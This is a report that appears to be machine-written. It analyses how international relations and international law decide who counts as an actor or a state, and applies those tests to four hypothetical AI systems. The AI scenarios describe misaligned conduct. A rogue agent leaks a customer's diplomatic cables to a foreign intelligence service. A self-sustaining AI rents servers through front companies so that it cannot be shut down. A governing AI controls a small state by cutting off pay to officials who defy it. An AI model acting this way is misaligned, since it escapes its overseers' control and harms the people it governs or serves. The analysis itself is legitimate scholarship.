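# Criteria for actorhood in international relations and whether AI systems could meet them

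## What counts as an actor in world politics, and which AI systems are in question

International relations is the study of how states deal with one another and with organizations, companies and movements, including through war, diplomacy, trade and international law. An actor in this field is an entity that can form its own aims and pursue them in dealings with states or other participants in world politics. Scholars agree that France is an actor but disagree about oil companies, churches, armed movements and the European Union, mostly because they use different criteria. Some look for recognition by states, while others look for effective power, unified decision-making or legal standing.

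AI systems that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step are a new kind of candidate for actorhood. A government that encounters one needs to know whether the system is a tool, in which case the government should talk to its owner, or a party that the government must deter or bargain with directly.

### Why the state became the standard actor

Most theories begin from anarchy in a technical sense, which Wunderlich defines in *European Integration, Global Governance and International Relations* as the absence of any legitimate authority above the state. Someone whose business partner breaks a contract can go to a court backed by the police, but a state whose neighbor breaks a treaty has no comparable authority to appeal to. Neorealists, who explain the behavior of states by this structure, conclude that every state must look after its own survival, and that the arms one state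 buys for safety frighten the next into buying more (the "security dilemma"). On this view, the actors that matter are those with armies and tax revenue.

Realists have had several reasons for putting the state first, and some leave more room for new kinds of actor than others. Hans Morgenthau, the leading American realist of the postwar years, argued in 1948 that the state was the only actor worth considering because organized power had historically taken that form, as Garcia Segura (1992) recounts in *La evolución del concepto de actor en la teoría de las relaciones internacionales*. If organized power took another form, a realist who applied this argument consistently would have to treat that form as an actor. The legal argument leaves less room for new actors, because the United Nations Charter treats states as sovereign equals and only states hold the full set of international powers,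 such as sending envoys and concluding treaties. Weenink, in *The Relevance of Being Important or the Importance of Being Relevant?*, reports a methodological reason, that a theorist who studies the most powerful actors has the best chance of understanding international politics, which sets weaker actors aside without denying that they exist.

A fourth reason, that international relations are by definition relations between states, is circular. Peter Willetts points out in *Transnational Actors and International Organizations in Global Politics* that this definition itself makes other actors secondary. An argument that an AI system cannot be an actor because it is not a state is circular in the same way.

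The state-centered view came under sustained criticism in the 1970s. Keohane and Nye (1971) took up an older remark by Arnold Wolfers that the Vatican and the Arabian-American Oil Company could sometimes affect the course of international events. Mansbach, Ferguson and Lampert then tried to measure how often non-state actors took part in such events. They took events from 1948 to 1972 from two databases and the *New York Times*, and coded each by who did what to whom. Non-state actors took part in 63.8 percent of the events, according to Garcia Segura. One weakness of this count is that it gives a treaty and a minor protest the same weight. Chadwick Alger, who studied the foreign relations of cities, also objected that newspapers report on the actors their editors already consider important and leave out cities and local groups, which, if true, would make the figure too low.

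Critics of the state-centered view agreed that states remained dominant. According to a thesis by Neves, they disagreed with its defenders about whether other participants could do more than operate inside a structure that states had built. Defenders granted that companies and movements had influence but denied that any of them could alter the basic structure, in which states monopolize the instruments of coercion. Altering that structure is a much higher standard than having influence, so an AI system could have a great deal of influence and still not meet it.

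### Actor, agent, legal person, moral agent

Discussions of AI often use "agent" and "actor" interchangeably, but the terms mean different things. An agent, in the philosophical sense, is a system that represents its surroundings, has goals, and can act on the world to pursue them. A fox meets this definition, but it is not an actor in world politics, because an actor's aims must also involve dealings with states or other participants.

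An international legal person holds rights or duties under international law and can, to some extent, assert or answer for them. The lawyer Ian Brownlie's standard definition, which Neves quotes and calls circular but useful, includes the capacity to protect one's rights by bringing international claims. A moral agent can understand and weigh the reasons for and against what it does, so others can sensibly expect it to meet a duty and blame it when it fails. A two-year-old is a legal person in domestic law but not a moral agent. A shell company is also a legal person, although it may have no aims apart from its owner's.

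Al Qaeda shows that an organization can be an actor in world politics with little or no legal standing. Turner (2004), in *Non-State Actors*, takes the attacks of September 11, 2001 as proof that a single non-state actor could change the course of international affairs. Al Qaeda had aims, planned for years and provoked an armed response from a superpower, but it could not conclude treaties or bring claims before an international court. Some lawyers would add that the laws of war place duties on armed groups and so give them a limited legal personality. Philosophers still disagree about group agency, so it remains unsettled whether Al Qaeda was also a moral agent, over and above the people in it.

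Some social theorists use "actor" for anything that affects an outcome, including speed bumps and viruses, but this report does not use the word that way.

### An early test and four criteria

The first attempts at a general test came from people who studied organizations that were clearly not states. In *The New International Actors*, Cosgrove and Twitchett (1970) studied the United Nations and the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. A test that began with sovereignty would have excluded both organizations immediately. Rhinard and Sjöstedt (2019), in *The EU as a Global Actor*, credit Cosgrove and Twitchett with inventing the concept of "actorness", the degree to which an entity can behave actively and deliberately toward others in the international system.

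Bruce Russett and Harvey Starr's *World Politics*, a textbook of the 1980s, contains a compact test that leaves sovereignty out. As Garcia Segura reports it, an entity is an international actor if

1. it performs significant and continuing functions in the international system;
2. the makers of states' foreign policy find its activity relevant, so that it influences what they decide;
3. it has some autonomy and freedom in its own decisions.

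A hurricane can pass the second part but fails the third, while a tourist who decides freely where to travel passes only the third. An AI system in a missile-warning network might easily pass the first two, since it runs continuously and generals care a great deal about its output, and still have no decisions of its own to make. Russett and Starr themselves noted that criteria of this kind are biased because they define actors in terms of the dominant one, the state. The bias is clear in the second part, under which an entity counts when foreign ministries take notice of it.

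This test yields four criteria, one of them by extension. The most important is autonomy, which critics of realism proposed as the replacement for sovereignty. Garcia Segura describes it as the ability to cause consequences in international politics through behavior that an observer could not predict by looking at other actors. This definition works well enough for companies and cities but is too broad for machines, because a faulty program is also unpredictable. An autonomous AI system would also need aims that its behavior serves and that do not simply repeat its operator's.

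Capacity to act means the ability to repeatedly make decisions and carry them out. Recognition, in the loose sense, is the attention that Russett and Starr's second condition requires, and Al Qaeda had plenty of it. In the strict sense, recognition is a state's acknowledgment that another entity is a state, a government or some other holder of international status, which Al Qaeda never received.

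Control of resources or territory extends the test, which does not mention it. An entity can hardly perform a continuing function without money, people or machines that others cannot withdraw at will. The case for including territory is weaker. Mansbach, Ferguson and Lampert wanted to drop it, along with sovereignty, from the definition of an actor. Entities other than states have also controlled territory. The British East India Company, a trading company with a royal charter, "ran a subcontinent", in the words of the Carnegie Endowment (1997).

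Most of these criteria are matters of degree. When Garcia Segura wrote, California had 29 million people and an economy that would have ranked sixth in the world, yet it faced limits in its foreign dealings that the United States did not. Garcia Segura concludes that actorhood is relative and temporary, so an entity may be an actor on one issue or in one period and not in another. This approach produces a very long list of actors, including individuals. By contrast, Phillip Taylor, whom Garcia Segura cites, included only the larger and more permanent actors. Scholars of the European Union have since drawn up competing lists of criteria, and *Actorness and the study of the EU's external action* shows that applying different lists to the same case can lead to different conclusions.

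### What scholars have asked about AI

Scholars have seldom applied such criteria to AI systems. In a 2024 literature review, *AI Technologies and International Relations*, Bode finds four main themes: the balance of power, governance, disinformation and ethics. Most of this work uses established frameworks. Writers on the balance of power ask what happens when one state leads in AI, and whether the rivalry between the United States and China will become an arms race. Burton, in *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines*, calls realist theory a useful starting point and gives the security dilemma as an example.

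Bode finds two views of technology in the strategic literature. In one, technology is a neutral instrument that states use for their own ends. In the other, it develops by its own logic, and states can only adapt. Neither view allows for a particular AI system with aims, because the first counts only the owners as actors and the second treats AI as a background condition. The ethical literature comes closer, since it covers what happens to agency, the ability to choose and to act on the choice, when people and machines make decisions together.

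One of three newer themes in Bode's review is who the relevant actors are, and Bode points to technology companies and the Global South. Companies control infrastructure and data that others need, and they gain influence when governments appoint company staff to expert panels. Where no binding international rules exist, the people who design and use the technology set the standards in practice. More human institutions therefore count as actors, but AI remains something they make, sell and regulate.

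Arsenault (2023), in *Review*, criticizes a book on AI and international relations theory for omitting Ryan Kiggins's argument that the field must reconsider what an international "actor" is as machines gain autonomy and decision-making power. Arsenault thought the AI of the time lacked agency because it could not act independently beyond its programmed instructions. That reason no longer holds, since AI systems now complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and choose steps that nobody specified. Whether this amounts to having their own aims is a separate question.

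### The AI systems in question

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers train the model by running it on vast quantities of examples and tasks and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its scores. Anyone who has the weights can copy them like any other file. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own task and its own context (the text and data it is working with). Thousands of instances of the same model can run at once, in different countries and on unrelated tasks.

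An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions over many steps, rather than only answering questions. It may search files, write and run programs, send messages or make payments. The term "agent" here describes a kind of product and leaves open whether the system is an agent in the philosophical sense.

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. This can happen without anyone designing it that way, because training rewards behavior that scores well, and different goals can produce the same good scores until circumstances change. A system's goals are separate from its power, so a badly misaligned system may be closely supervised, and a system beyond anyone's control may be harmless or even useful.

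Four cases, which differ in who can stop the system and in what it controls, make the question of actorhood concrete.

A supervised AI acts for a company or state that can stop it. For example, a foreign ministry in a dispute over fishing rights might let an AI agent exchange draft offers overnight with the other country's system. Officials would read the record each morning and could withdraw an offer or switch the agent off.

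A rogue AI acts against its operator's wishes but still runs on the operator's machines. For example, an agent that maintains servers for a cloud company might begin passing a customer's diplomatic cables to a foreign intelligence service in return for favors. Even if the company didn't notice at first, the agent would still depend on the company's chips and electricity, and it would stop when engineers found it and cut it off.

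A self-sustaining AI pays for and maintains its own operation, and no single party can shut it down. For example, instances of one model might use income from programming work to rent servers in a dozen countries through front companies. If police in one country seized the servers there, the instances elsewhere would keep running and rent replacements.

A governing AI exercises effective authority over people in a territory, either openly or behind a human government. In a small state after a civil war, for example, the president might sign whatever decrees an AI system drafts because the system runs the payroll, police dispatch and central bank, and officials who defy it go unpaid. Foreign ambassadors would still present their credentials to the president.

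## Whether recognition makes an actor or only acknowledges one

Lawyers disagree about what recognition in the strict sense changes. Somaliland declared its independence from Somalia in 1991 and has governed itself since. No state recognized it until Israel did so on December 26, 2025, according to Sthoeger, a lawyer who has advised Somaliland's government. Under the constitutive theory, recognition creates a state, so Somaliland became one that day, but only in its dealings with Israel. Under the declaratory theory, recognition acknowledges a state that already exists, so Israel's decision did not affect whether Somaliland was a state. It had either been one for years or still was not one.

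Under the theory that recognition creates actorhood, foreign ministries can confer that status on an AI system or withhold it. If recognition instead only acknowledges actorhood, the system's status depends on what it controls and whom it governs.

### The constitutive view

Lassa Oppenheim, whose 1905 treatise became a standard work in English, held that a state becomes an international person only through recognition. One argument for this view is based on consent. If states owe only the duties they have accepted, a new state can't acquire rights against France, for example, merely by coming into existence, because France would then have duties it never agreed to. A more practical argument is that no court has general authority to rule on who is a state, so the existing states have to do it.

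Deciding whom to recognize gives states a great deal of power. Federico Tinoco seized control of Costa Rica in 1917, and the United States refused to recognize his government, which later declared war on Germany. Secretary of State Robert Lansing advised President Wilson in 1919 that the United States could not consider Costa Rica and Germany to be at war, because the government that had declared war had no legal existence. Costa Rica therefore could not sign the peace treaty.

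Lauterpacht (1944), in *Recognition of States in International Law*, cites Lansing's memorandum and objects to the doctrine behind it. International law set out in minute detail how states must respect one another's independence, yet on the usual view a state could deny a new community any independence by declining to recognize it. Lauterpacht compares this to the old right to declare war, which let a state escape its peacetime duties whenever it chose.

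Lauterpacht's solution was a duty to recognize, which he set out in full in *Recognition in International Law* (1947). In his account, international law sets the conditions of statehood, but no central body can certify that an entity meets them. Each existing state therefore does so on behalf of the legal system, and it must grant recognition when the conditions hold. Recognition both declares that the entity meets the conditions and creates the full rights and duties of statehood between it and the recognizing state. Before recognition, the new community has only the rights that others have conceded or that humanity and justice require.

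Lauterpacht's main evidence was the rule against premature recognition. Almost all lawyers agreed that a state wrongs another by recognizing its breakaway region while it still has a real chance of winning the region back. They had argued in these terms about France's recognition of the United States in 1778 and American recognition of Panama in 1903. Lauterpacht reasoned that if law can forbid recognition, then recognition is not purely a matter of policy.

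That inference is weaker than it looks, because a rule against recognizing too early does not imply that anyone must ever recognize. Kunz replied in *Critical Remarks on Lauterpacht's Recognition in International Law* that his own 1928 survey of state practice had found neither a right to recognition nor a duty to grant it. Lauterpacht admitted that governments had not followed the principle uniformly and that most writers rejected it. Kunz's account better describes what states do.

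The disagreement would matter a great deal for an AI. In Oppenheim's view, states could refuse to recognize a community with an AI ruler for any reason, including dislike of machines, whereas in Lauterpacht's they would have to recognize the community if it met the legal conditions.

### The declaratory view

The usual statement of those conditions is article 1 of the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933), an inter-American treaty. A state should have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Under article 3, a state's political existence does not depend on recognition, and an unrecognized state may defend its independence and organize itself as it sees fit. Few states are parties to the convention, but lawyers commonly regard the four criteria as customary law, which binds states without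 a treaty, as the textbook chapter *International Legal Persons* explains.

European governments faced the question again when Yugoslavia broke up, and they asked a commission of judges under Robert Badinter for advice. In *Opinion No. 1*, of November 29, 1991, the commission treated the existence of a state as a question of fact and the effects of recognition as purely declaratory. It defined a state as a community with a territory and a population subject to an organized political authority. It found Yugoslavia "in process of dissolution" because the federal bodies no longer represented the republics or held effective power. Yugoslavia's United Nations membership and general recognition did not keep it in existence.

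The declaratory view also explains why unrecognized authorities still have obligations. When Israeli forces shot down British aircraft in January 1949, Britain said it would claim compensation, although it had not yet recognized Israel. Similarly, William Howard Taft, arbitrating a dispute between Britain and Costa Rica in 1923, found that Tinoco had in fact governed the country. Other states had refused recognition because of how Tinoco took power, and Taft held that such refusals were poor evidence about who was in control. Lansing, who judged the same government by its recognition, reached the opposite conclusion.

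The fullest modern defense of the declaratory view is James Crawford's *The Creation of States in International Law* (1979, revised in 2006). In *Recognition of states and governments*, Crawford (2019) summarizes the view as holding that recognition has limited legal effects. *The Creation of States* treats statehood as a legal status that rules attach to certain facts, not as a plain physical fact, much as a treaty is more than ink on paper. The rules can therefore require more than effective control.

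### Where each theory runs into trouble

The standard objection to the constitutive view is that it makes statehood relative. Somaliland would be a state for Israel and part of Somalia for Kenya. *Recognition of States*, an article in the *American Journal of International Law*, presents the duty to recognize as a convenient way of avoiding this anomaly. A defender of the constitutive view can also accept the relativity, because treaties bind only the states that join them and nobody finds that absurd. But the duties that depend on recognition include leaving the other party's territory alone, and a state that could escape them by withholding recognition would have a motive to withhold it. Lauterpacht's duty to recognize is meant to prevent this, but each state would still judge for itself whether the conditions for recognition had been met.

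The declaratory view has difficulty with entities that pass the factual tests and still go unrecognized. In 1965 the white minority government of Southern Rhodesia declared independence from Britain. It had a territory, a population, courts and an army, and it lasted 14 years, but the United Nations Security Council called on all states not to recognize it, and no state did. In 1983, nine years after Turkish troops invaded Cyprus, Turkish Cypriots declared a state in the north of the island. The Council again called on states not to recognize it, and only Turkey does.

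Lawyers call this the duty of non-recognition. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, wrote in 2001 that no state may recognize as lawful a situation created by a state's serious breach of a peremptory norm, which is a rule that no treaty can override, such as the ban on aggression. Opinio Juris' *Two Distinct Legal Regimes of State Recognition* (2026) quotes a recent application of this duty, the International Court of Justice's opinion that no state may recognize as legal the situation arising from Israel's unlawful presence in the occupied Palestinian territory.

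Crawford replies that Southern Rhodesia never became a state, because the rules of statehood include self-determination, a people's right to choose its political status, and its government had shut out the majority. Other lawyers think that it was a state, though an illegal one, and that other states had to deny it the benefits of statehood. Crawford's version fits the practice better, since governments treated the declaration of independence as void. But it makes the declaratory view much less simple, because an observer can no longer tell whether something is a state by checking who controls the territory.

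States could refuse to recognize an AI that seized an island and ran it well, even if its control were complete, on the ground that the islanders had never chosen their ruler. States refused to recognize Southern Rhodesia on similar grounds.

### The Montevideo criteria applied to AI

Kumar (2024), in *Challenges Facing the Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States*, criticizes the four criteria as rigid, but they are fairly loose, at least about size. A state can be tiny, with disputed borders and an unpleasant government. Article 1 does not mention human beings, although the delegates in 1933 almost certainly had only humans in mind.

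One criterion for statehood is a permanent population. The employees and customers around a supervised or rogue AI already belong to the population of some state. A self-sustaining AI has no population unless its own instances count. A governing AI has people under its authority, but they were the country's population before it took over.

There is a case for counting the running instances of an AI model as a population. Nauru, a member of the United Nations, has about 12,000 inhabitants, and more copies of a popular model than that may be running at one time. A state's inhabitants also come and go, so constant turnover would not by itself disqualify the instances.

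The analogy fails first over counting, because whoever controls the servers can start ten thousand instances in the morning and stop them in the afternoon. They could therefore make the population as large as the claim required. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) raise a related objection to AI personhood. They argue that even if today's leading systems were conscious, their consciousness would be the wrong kind for personhood, and that the systems' "swarm-like nature" makes this problem worse.

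The Badinter commission's definition requires a population *subject to* a political authority. If an AI's instances all pursue the same goals, they resemble the staff of a ministry more than the inhabitants of a country, and the AI would be claiming to govern itself. Instances with interests of their own, which could disobey and sometimes did, would look more like a people but less like parts of a single AI actor.

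Neither a supervised AI nor a rogue AI has a defined territory, since both run in buildings that belong to someone else. The self-sustaining AI rents its servers, and even if it bought the data centers through a front company, it would own property and not territory. A landowner in Virginia can keep out trespassers but is still subject to the police, the tax office and the Virginia legislature. Even an embassy, which the local police may not enter without consent, stands on the host country's territory.

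An AI could turn a data center into territory only by displacing the surrounding state, with enough force or leverage that local police and courts lost all authority inside. Even then, the building would depend on outside electricity, cooling water and cables. States also depend on imports, but they can usually find another supplier, while a data center can rarely change its power grid.

The administrative court in Cologne considered a claim of this sort in 1978. Sealand is a wartime anti-aircraft platform off the English coast whose occupants had declared it a principality. A man who had taken Sealand's nationality asked the court to confirm that he was no longer German. The court refused, holding that territory must be a natural part of the earth's surface, which ruled out a platform on pillars, and that a people must share a communal life and not merely a business interest. This was one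 national court's ruling, and other judges need not follow it, but its second reason would still count against a population of AI instances that existed to earn the money for their own servers.

The governing AI is the only one of the four with territory in the legal sense, and again it belongs to the existing country.

Lawyers read the government criterion as requiring effective authority over the territory and its people, and Crawford adds independence from other states. Manchukuo, which Japan set up in northeast China in 1932, had ministries and an emperor but lacked that independence because it took its orders from Tokyo. A supervised AI governs nobody, and a rogue AI that leaks diplomatic cables influences a few officials but does not govern them. The self-sustaining AI allocates money and tasks among its instances, as a company's head office does among its branches.

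The governing AI passes easily, but only as the government of a state that already exists. A state survives a change of government, even a violent one, so the small country would keep its seat at the United Nations and its debts. The Badinter commission treated a country's internal political organization as a matter of fact, relevant to determining who actually controlled the population and territory. On that approach, the AI's role behind the president would be another fact about how the country is run. The independence requirement could still be a problem, because the country might come to resemble Manchukuo if a foreign power owned the data center and could shut the system down.

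**A capacity to enter into relations with other states.** Crawford and other critics consider this capacity a consequence of statehood, not a condition for it, since an entity acquires the legal capacity to conclude treaties by being a state. In practice, all four systems could conduct relations with other states. The supervised AI already exchanges draft offers on fishing rights, though in the ministry's name. The rogue AI trades cables for favors, and the self-sustaining AI could write to any foreign ministry. None of them has the legal capacity. The governing AI comes closest, because the president signs what it drafts, and other states accept the president's signature as binding on the country.

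Under the declaratory view, therefore, an AI could not be a state in any of the four cases, but it could be the effective government of a state with human inhabitants. Taft's reasoning about Tinoco would apply to such a government with little change.

### Whether states could acknowledge a non-human ruler

Lauterpacht and Crawford took for granted that rulers are human. In *Sovereignty and the UFO*, the American political scientists Wendt and Duvall (2008) examine this assumption. They observe that theorists dispute nearly everything about sovereignty except that only humans can hold it. For millennia people believed that gods and nature shared in rule. Wendt and Duvall argue that the belief in exclusively human rule is a historical achievement, and that modern states depend on it when they ask for loyalty and taxes. They ask to whom people would be loyal if God appeared visibly on earth.

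Their evidence is that no state had searched systematically for unidentified flying objects, even though people had reported more than 100,000 of them since 1947, with many of the reports coming from militaries. Wendt and Duvall argue that nobody has ruled out that some are alien spacecraft, though they don't claim that any are. They think this possibility threatens modern rule in three ways. Visitors with better technology could conquer humanity. Even friendly visitors would create pressure for a single world government, which would end the system of separate states. And a superior intelligence nearby might itself be sovereign, so humans would no longer be the only candidates for sovereignty.

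Wendt and Duvall then apply the jurist Carl Schmitt's definition of the sovereign as whoever decides when the normal rules no longer apply. A government that wanted to declare aliens an emergency would first have to admit that they might exist, and that admission would undermine the assumption on which its authority rests. Wendt and Duvall conclude that states therefore make no decision and treat the subject as ridiculous. They argue that states tolerate research on animal minds because any minds that animals have lie safely "beneath" human rule, whereas a superior intelligence would be "above" it.

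The political scientist Henry Farrell replied within weeks, in a post now on Good Authority. He objected that the article never shows that the assumption about human rule *caused* the neglect, for instance by tracing how officials made their decisions. Governments also ignore astrology and the military uses of prayer, he argued, and these do not threaten human sovereignty, so a more ordinary explanation probably covers all these cases. He added that the United States had funded a search for radio signals from distant civilizations, which should have been just as unthinkable if the article were right.

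Duvall and Wendt (2008), in *but you wont find it that way*, conceded that the theory was unproven. They responded to the point about the radio search by arguing that aliens many light years away pose no threat to anyone's rule on earth. This is consistent with the original article, which stressed the difference between here and far away. But it does little to answer Farrell's main complaint, because an explanation based on governments' failure to act needs evidence about why they failed to act.

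Murphy (2023), in *The "UFO Taboo" Is What IR Theorists Make of It*, looked for the taboo within the discipline by counting citations to the UFO article. It had fewer than the three articles Wendt published before it and more than the three after, so the counts are inconclusive. Murphy found that most of the citing articles mention the piece but avoid its discussion of extraterrestrials. Murphy also notes that the United States has since set up an office for unidentified objects with formal reporting procedures, which counts against the strongest form of the thesis, that a modern state cannot even ask the question.

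An advanced AI would be nearby and possibly superior, the two features that matter in Wendt and Duvall's account. But states have not ignored AI. They fund it, test it and regulate it, apparently without fearing for their own foundations. If the theory applies to AI, it applies at a later step, when a government would have to address an AI as a ruler. Ambassadors to the small country might go on calling the system the president's software long after they knew it made the decisions. That would fit the theory, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that the law already provides a human who can sign for the country, and diplomats have every reason to keep dealing with that person.

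### What a single act of recognition would do

If one state recognized a self-sustaining AI as a state, then under Oppenheim's theory the AI would become an international person only for that state. Under the declaratory theory, recognition could not make up for the AI's lack of a population and territory. Lauterpacht called recognizing a community that lacks the conditions of statehood an abuse of the power to recognize, and thought an international tribunal would probably hold such recognition invalid.

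Recognition could still have large practical effects inside the recognizing country. Courts usually follow their own government on what counts as a foreign state, and foreign states enjoy broad immunity from lawsuits and from the seizure of their property. If an AI's servers had that protection, creditors and police could not easily reach it there. The host would take on a risk, because a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to injure third countries. Other governments would owe the AI nothing and could keep treating it as software to be removed.

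Recognition by a single state, Israel, gave Somaliland a bilateral relationship but not a seat at the United Nations, which requires the Security Council's recommendation and a two-thirds vote of the General Assembly. Israel Herald's *Breakaway region opens first embassy in Israel* reports that Somaliland opened an embassy in Jerusalem in June 2026, when Israel was still the only state to have recognized it. In November, Israel's ambassador presented credentials in Hargeisa, becoming the first ambassador any sovereign state had accredited there, according to Israel National News' *Historic first* (2026).

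Somalia rejected Israel's recognition of Somaliland as a violation of its sovereignty and territorial integrity, as Alemnow records. According to Opinio Juris, recognition is lawful if it is not premature and does not endorse a situation produced by an unlawful act. The post concludes that Israel's recognition, on its face, passes both tests. Israel's political motives do not settle whether the recognition was lawful. According to the University of Birmingham's *Recognition of Somaliland*, states mostly recognize other states for political reasons, but the legal criteria still determine whether they acted lawfully.

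Those tests would work differently for the AI cases. Recognizing a self-sustaining AI without territory would take nothing from any parent state, so nobody could make Somalia's complaint. Recognizing the governing AI in place of the president would be more serious, because the country could call it intervention. Germany and Italy recognized Franco's side in November 1936, near the start of the Spanish civil war, and Lauterpacht used the case to show how much damage an unrestricted right to choose between governments can do. The duty of non-recognition might not apply automatically, because the International Law Commission's rule covers breaches by states and would not cover an AI that acted for no state. The Security Council could impose the duty by resolution, as it did for Southern Rhodesia.

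A state could more easily give an AI some legal standing under its own law. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sent the Senate a bill in May 2026 to create a corporate category for businesses that AI operates, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) thinks there is little question that a state could confer such legal personality and that other states would probably accept it, but argues that none should do so at present. Saudi Arabia announced citizenship for a robot named Sophia in 2017, which Chesterman dismisses as a publicity stunt.

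States routinely accept the legal personality of foreign companies without making them sovereign. An Argentine company run by an AI could own property and sue in New York, but the Argentine legislature could abolish its legal form by statute, whereas a recognized state does not depend on another state's legislature for its existence.

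## Actorness as a matter of degree: tests from the study of the European Union

An entity can be partly able to act abroad, whereas a government either recognizes a state or does not. Scholars began to take this partial ability seriously because of the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union. In the 1970s the Community negotiated trade agreements for all its members, as a single country would, but it had no army, and each member ran its own foreign policy.

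According to Niemann and Bretherton's *EU external policy at the crossroads* (2013), scholars who looked for sovereignty saw the European Community only as an organization through which governments pursued their separate interests. This description fitted defense well enough but trade badly, because a country that wanted lower European tariffs had to negotiate with the Community's executive, the Commission, rather than with France or Italy. Wunderlich concludes from research on the Union that actorness does not require sovereignty.

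### The first measurements

Gunnar Sjöstedt's *The External Role of the European Community* (1977) was the first systematic attempt to measure the Community's ability to act. Rhinard and Sjöstedt recall that it began with two minimum conditions. An observer must be able to distinguish the entity from its surroundings, and the entity must hold together to some degree. An entity that meets both has autonomy, which Sjöstedt considered necessary but not sufficient for acting. It also needs ways to state its interests, mobilize resources, make decisions (especially urgent ones), and carry them out through a network of agents.

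Sjöstedt treated the ability to act as a matter of degree, so the Community could be a partial or potential actor. He also distinguished ability from behavior. An action counted as the Community's only if it came from the Community's own system and expressed the identity of the whole. A French protest to Washington would not count, even if every other member privately agreed with it.

Christopher Hill was more skeptical. In 1993, when many people hoped for a common European foreign policy, he described a "capability-expectations gap" between what people expected the Community to do and what it could deliver, given its members' ability to agree, its resources and its instruments. *The Capability-Expectations Gap in a Time of War* (Hill 2025) traces the original argument to sovereignty, which governments had given up in trade policy but were far from giving up in foreign policy. An entity's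 reputation can therefore far exceed its abilities, which is a reason for caution about judging an actor by how others see it.

### The criteria in use since 1998

Joseph Jupille and James Caporaso thought that earlier studies lacked a clear test of whether the Union was an actor, and in 1998 they proposed four criteria: recognition, authority, autonomy and cohesion.

Recognition is used loosely here to mean that others accept the entity and deal with it. Groenleer and van Schaik (2005), in *The EU as an ‘Intergovernmental’ Actor in Foreign Affairs*, distinguish formal and informal recognition. Other countries recognize the Union formally when they admit it to an organization or a treaty, and informally when they approach its representatives instead of the national governments.

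Authority is the legal competence to act on a subject. The Union's members delegate this authority to it by treaty. The Union can also have informal authority, for example because the Commission's staff have expertise that national officials lack.

To be autonomous, an entity needs institutions distinct from those of its members and some freedom to form goals, make decisions and carry them out. Jupille and Caporaso compare the actual outcome with the one they would expect if separate states bargained on the basis of power and interest. If the Union's institutions make no difference to the outcome, they have no autonomy.

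Cohesion is the degree to which an entity's members work together, and it comes in four kinds. Members have value cohesion when they share basic goals, and tactical cohesion when they can reconcile differing goals, for example by offering a reluctant government a concession on another issue. They have procedural cohesion when they agree on how to handle disputes, and output cohesion when they produce common policies, however much they disagreed in the process.

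Charlotte Bretherton and John Vogler paid more attention to the world outside the Union in their three-part model. Presence is the influence an entity has beyond its borders merely by existing, as when European farm subsidies lower the prices that African farmers get. Opportunity is the surrounding events and ideas that help or hinder action, including what others expect of the entity. Capability is the ability to make and carry out policy, which depends on consistent commitments, coherent decisions and available instruments.

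Opportunity lies outside the entity, so actorness can fall without any change inside it. In *A global actor past its peak?*, Bretherton and Vogler examine whether this happened to the Union after the mid-2000s. Niemann and Bretherton report that the paper concludes that even stronger institutions would not fully make up for the opportunity the Union had lost as the international structure changed.

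In later work on climate policy, Vogler lists four outward signs of an actor: autonomy, volition, negotiating capability and the ability to use policy instruments. Volition is having purposes and acting on them. Negotiating capability is being able to hold talks and reach agreements, and policy instruments are means such as tariffs, aid and sanctions. Jupille and Caporaso include forming goals under autonomy, so they have no separate criterion for volition. This omission matters little for the Union, whose members announce its purposes in treaties and declarations, but volition is often the main uncertainty with an AI system.

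### High in trade, lower in foreign policy

The Union scores high in trade because its members have given it exclusive competence over most trade policy, and the Commission negotiates for all of them. It scores lower in foreign and security policy, where most decisions need every government's consent. The members split publicly over the Iraq war, for example.

Even in trade, the Union does not fully meet every criterion. In a master's thesis, *The European Union as an Actor in Bilateral Trade Relations*, Avramidis (2026) rates its performance in the trade agreement with Canada as weak, moderate or strong on five criteria drawn from both models. Authority and recognition were strong, while capability and opportunity were moderate. Autonomy was limited because governments insisted on a "mixed" agreement, which each member state also had to ratify and could therefore block. The overall rating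 was medium.

Foreign policy can also be more unified than the formal rules would predict. At the 1998 conference that created the International Criminal Court, Britain and France took different positions from the other EU members. In 2002 the United States asked European foreign ministers for separate agreements exempting Americans from the court's jurisdiction. The ministers answered with common principles that restricted such deals, and by 2005, when Groenleer and van Schaik wrote, no member had negotiated one. A senior American official eventually suggested a single agreement with the whole Union. Groenleer and van Schaik attribute this unity partly to habit, because the same national officials had worked together on court matters for years.

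### The four AI cases

For an AI system, authority means legal or accepted competence over a subject, autonomy means independence from its operator, and cohesion means agreement among its parts. The scores below are judgments about the four cases, on Avramidis's scale.

| Case | Recognition | Authority | Autonomy | Cohesion | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised AI | Weak | Moderate | Weak | Strong | Autonomy |
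| Rogue AI | Moderate | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Authority |
| Self-sustaining AI | Weak | Weak | Strong | Moderate | Authority and recognition |
| Governing AI | Weak if hidden, strong if open | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Recognition, while hidden |

The supervised AI that exchanges draft fishing offers has moderate authority. The ministry delegated the task to it, much as the Union's members delegate trade talks to the Commission, but the ministry can take the task back at any time, whereas the Union's members would have to change a treaty. Recognition is weak because the other country's officials regard the ministry as their counterpart. Cohesion is strong because one system works from one set of instructions.

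The supervised AI fails on autonomy. It may choose which offer to make next, but Avramidis distinguishes this freedom to choose means from pursuing an agenda that the principal (the party who delegated the task) does not want. If the system faithfully does what the ministry wants, an observer has no evidence that it has an agenda of its own.

The rogue AI pursues ends that its operator does not share, but its autonomy is only moderate because the operator owns the machines and can cut it off. Its recognition is also moderate. A foreign intelligence service trades favors with it, but the score would drop if the service thought it was dealing with a human employee. The AI is cohesive because it is a single agent with a single scheme. It fails on authority because the cloud company gave it access to the servers but not the right to pass on a customer's cables.

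The self-sustaining AI has strong autonomy, because no single party controls its income or its servers. Its cohesion is moderate, because its copies in a dozen countries might disagree. It fails on authority, which legally belongs to the front companies, and on recognition, because customers and landlords think they are dealing with those companies. If governments began to negotiate with it openly, its recognition would rise even if the system itself hadn't changed.

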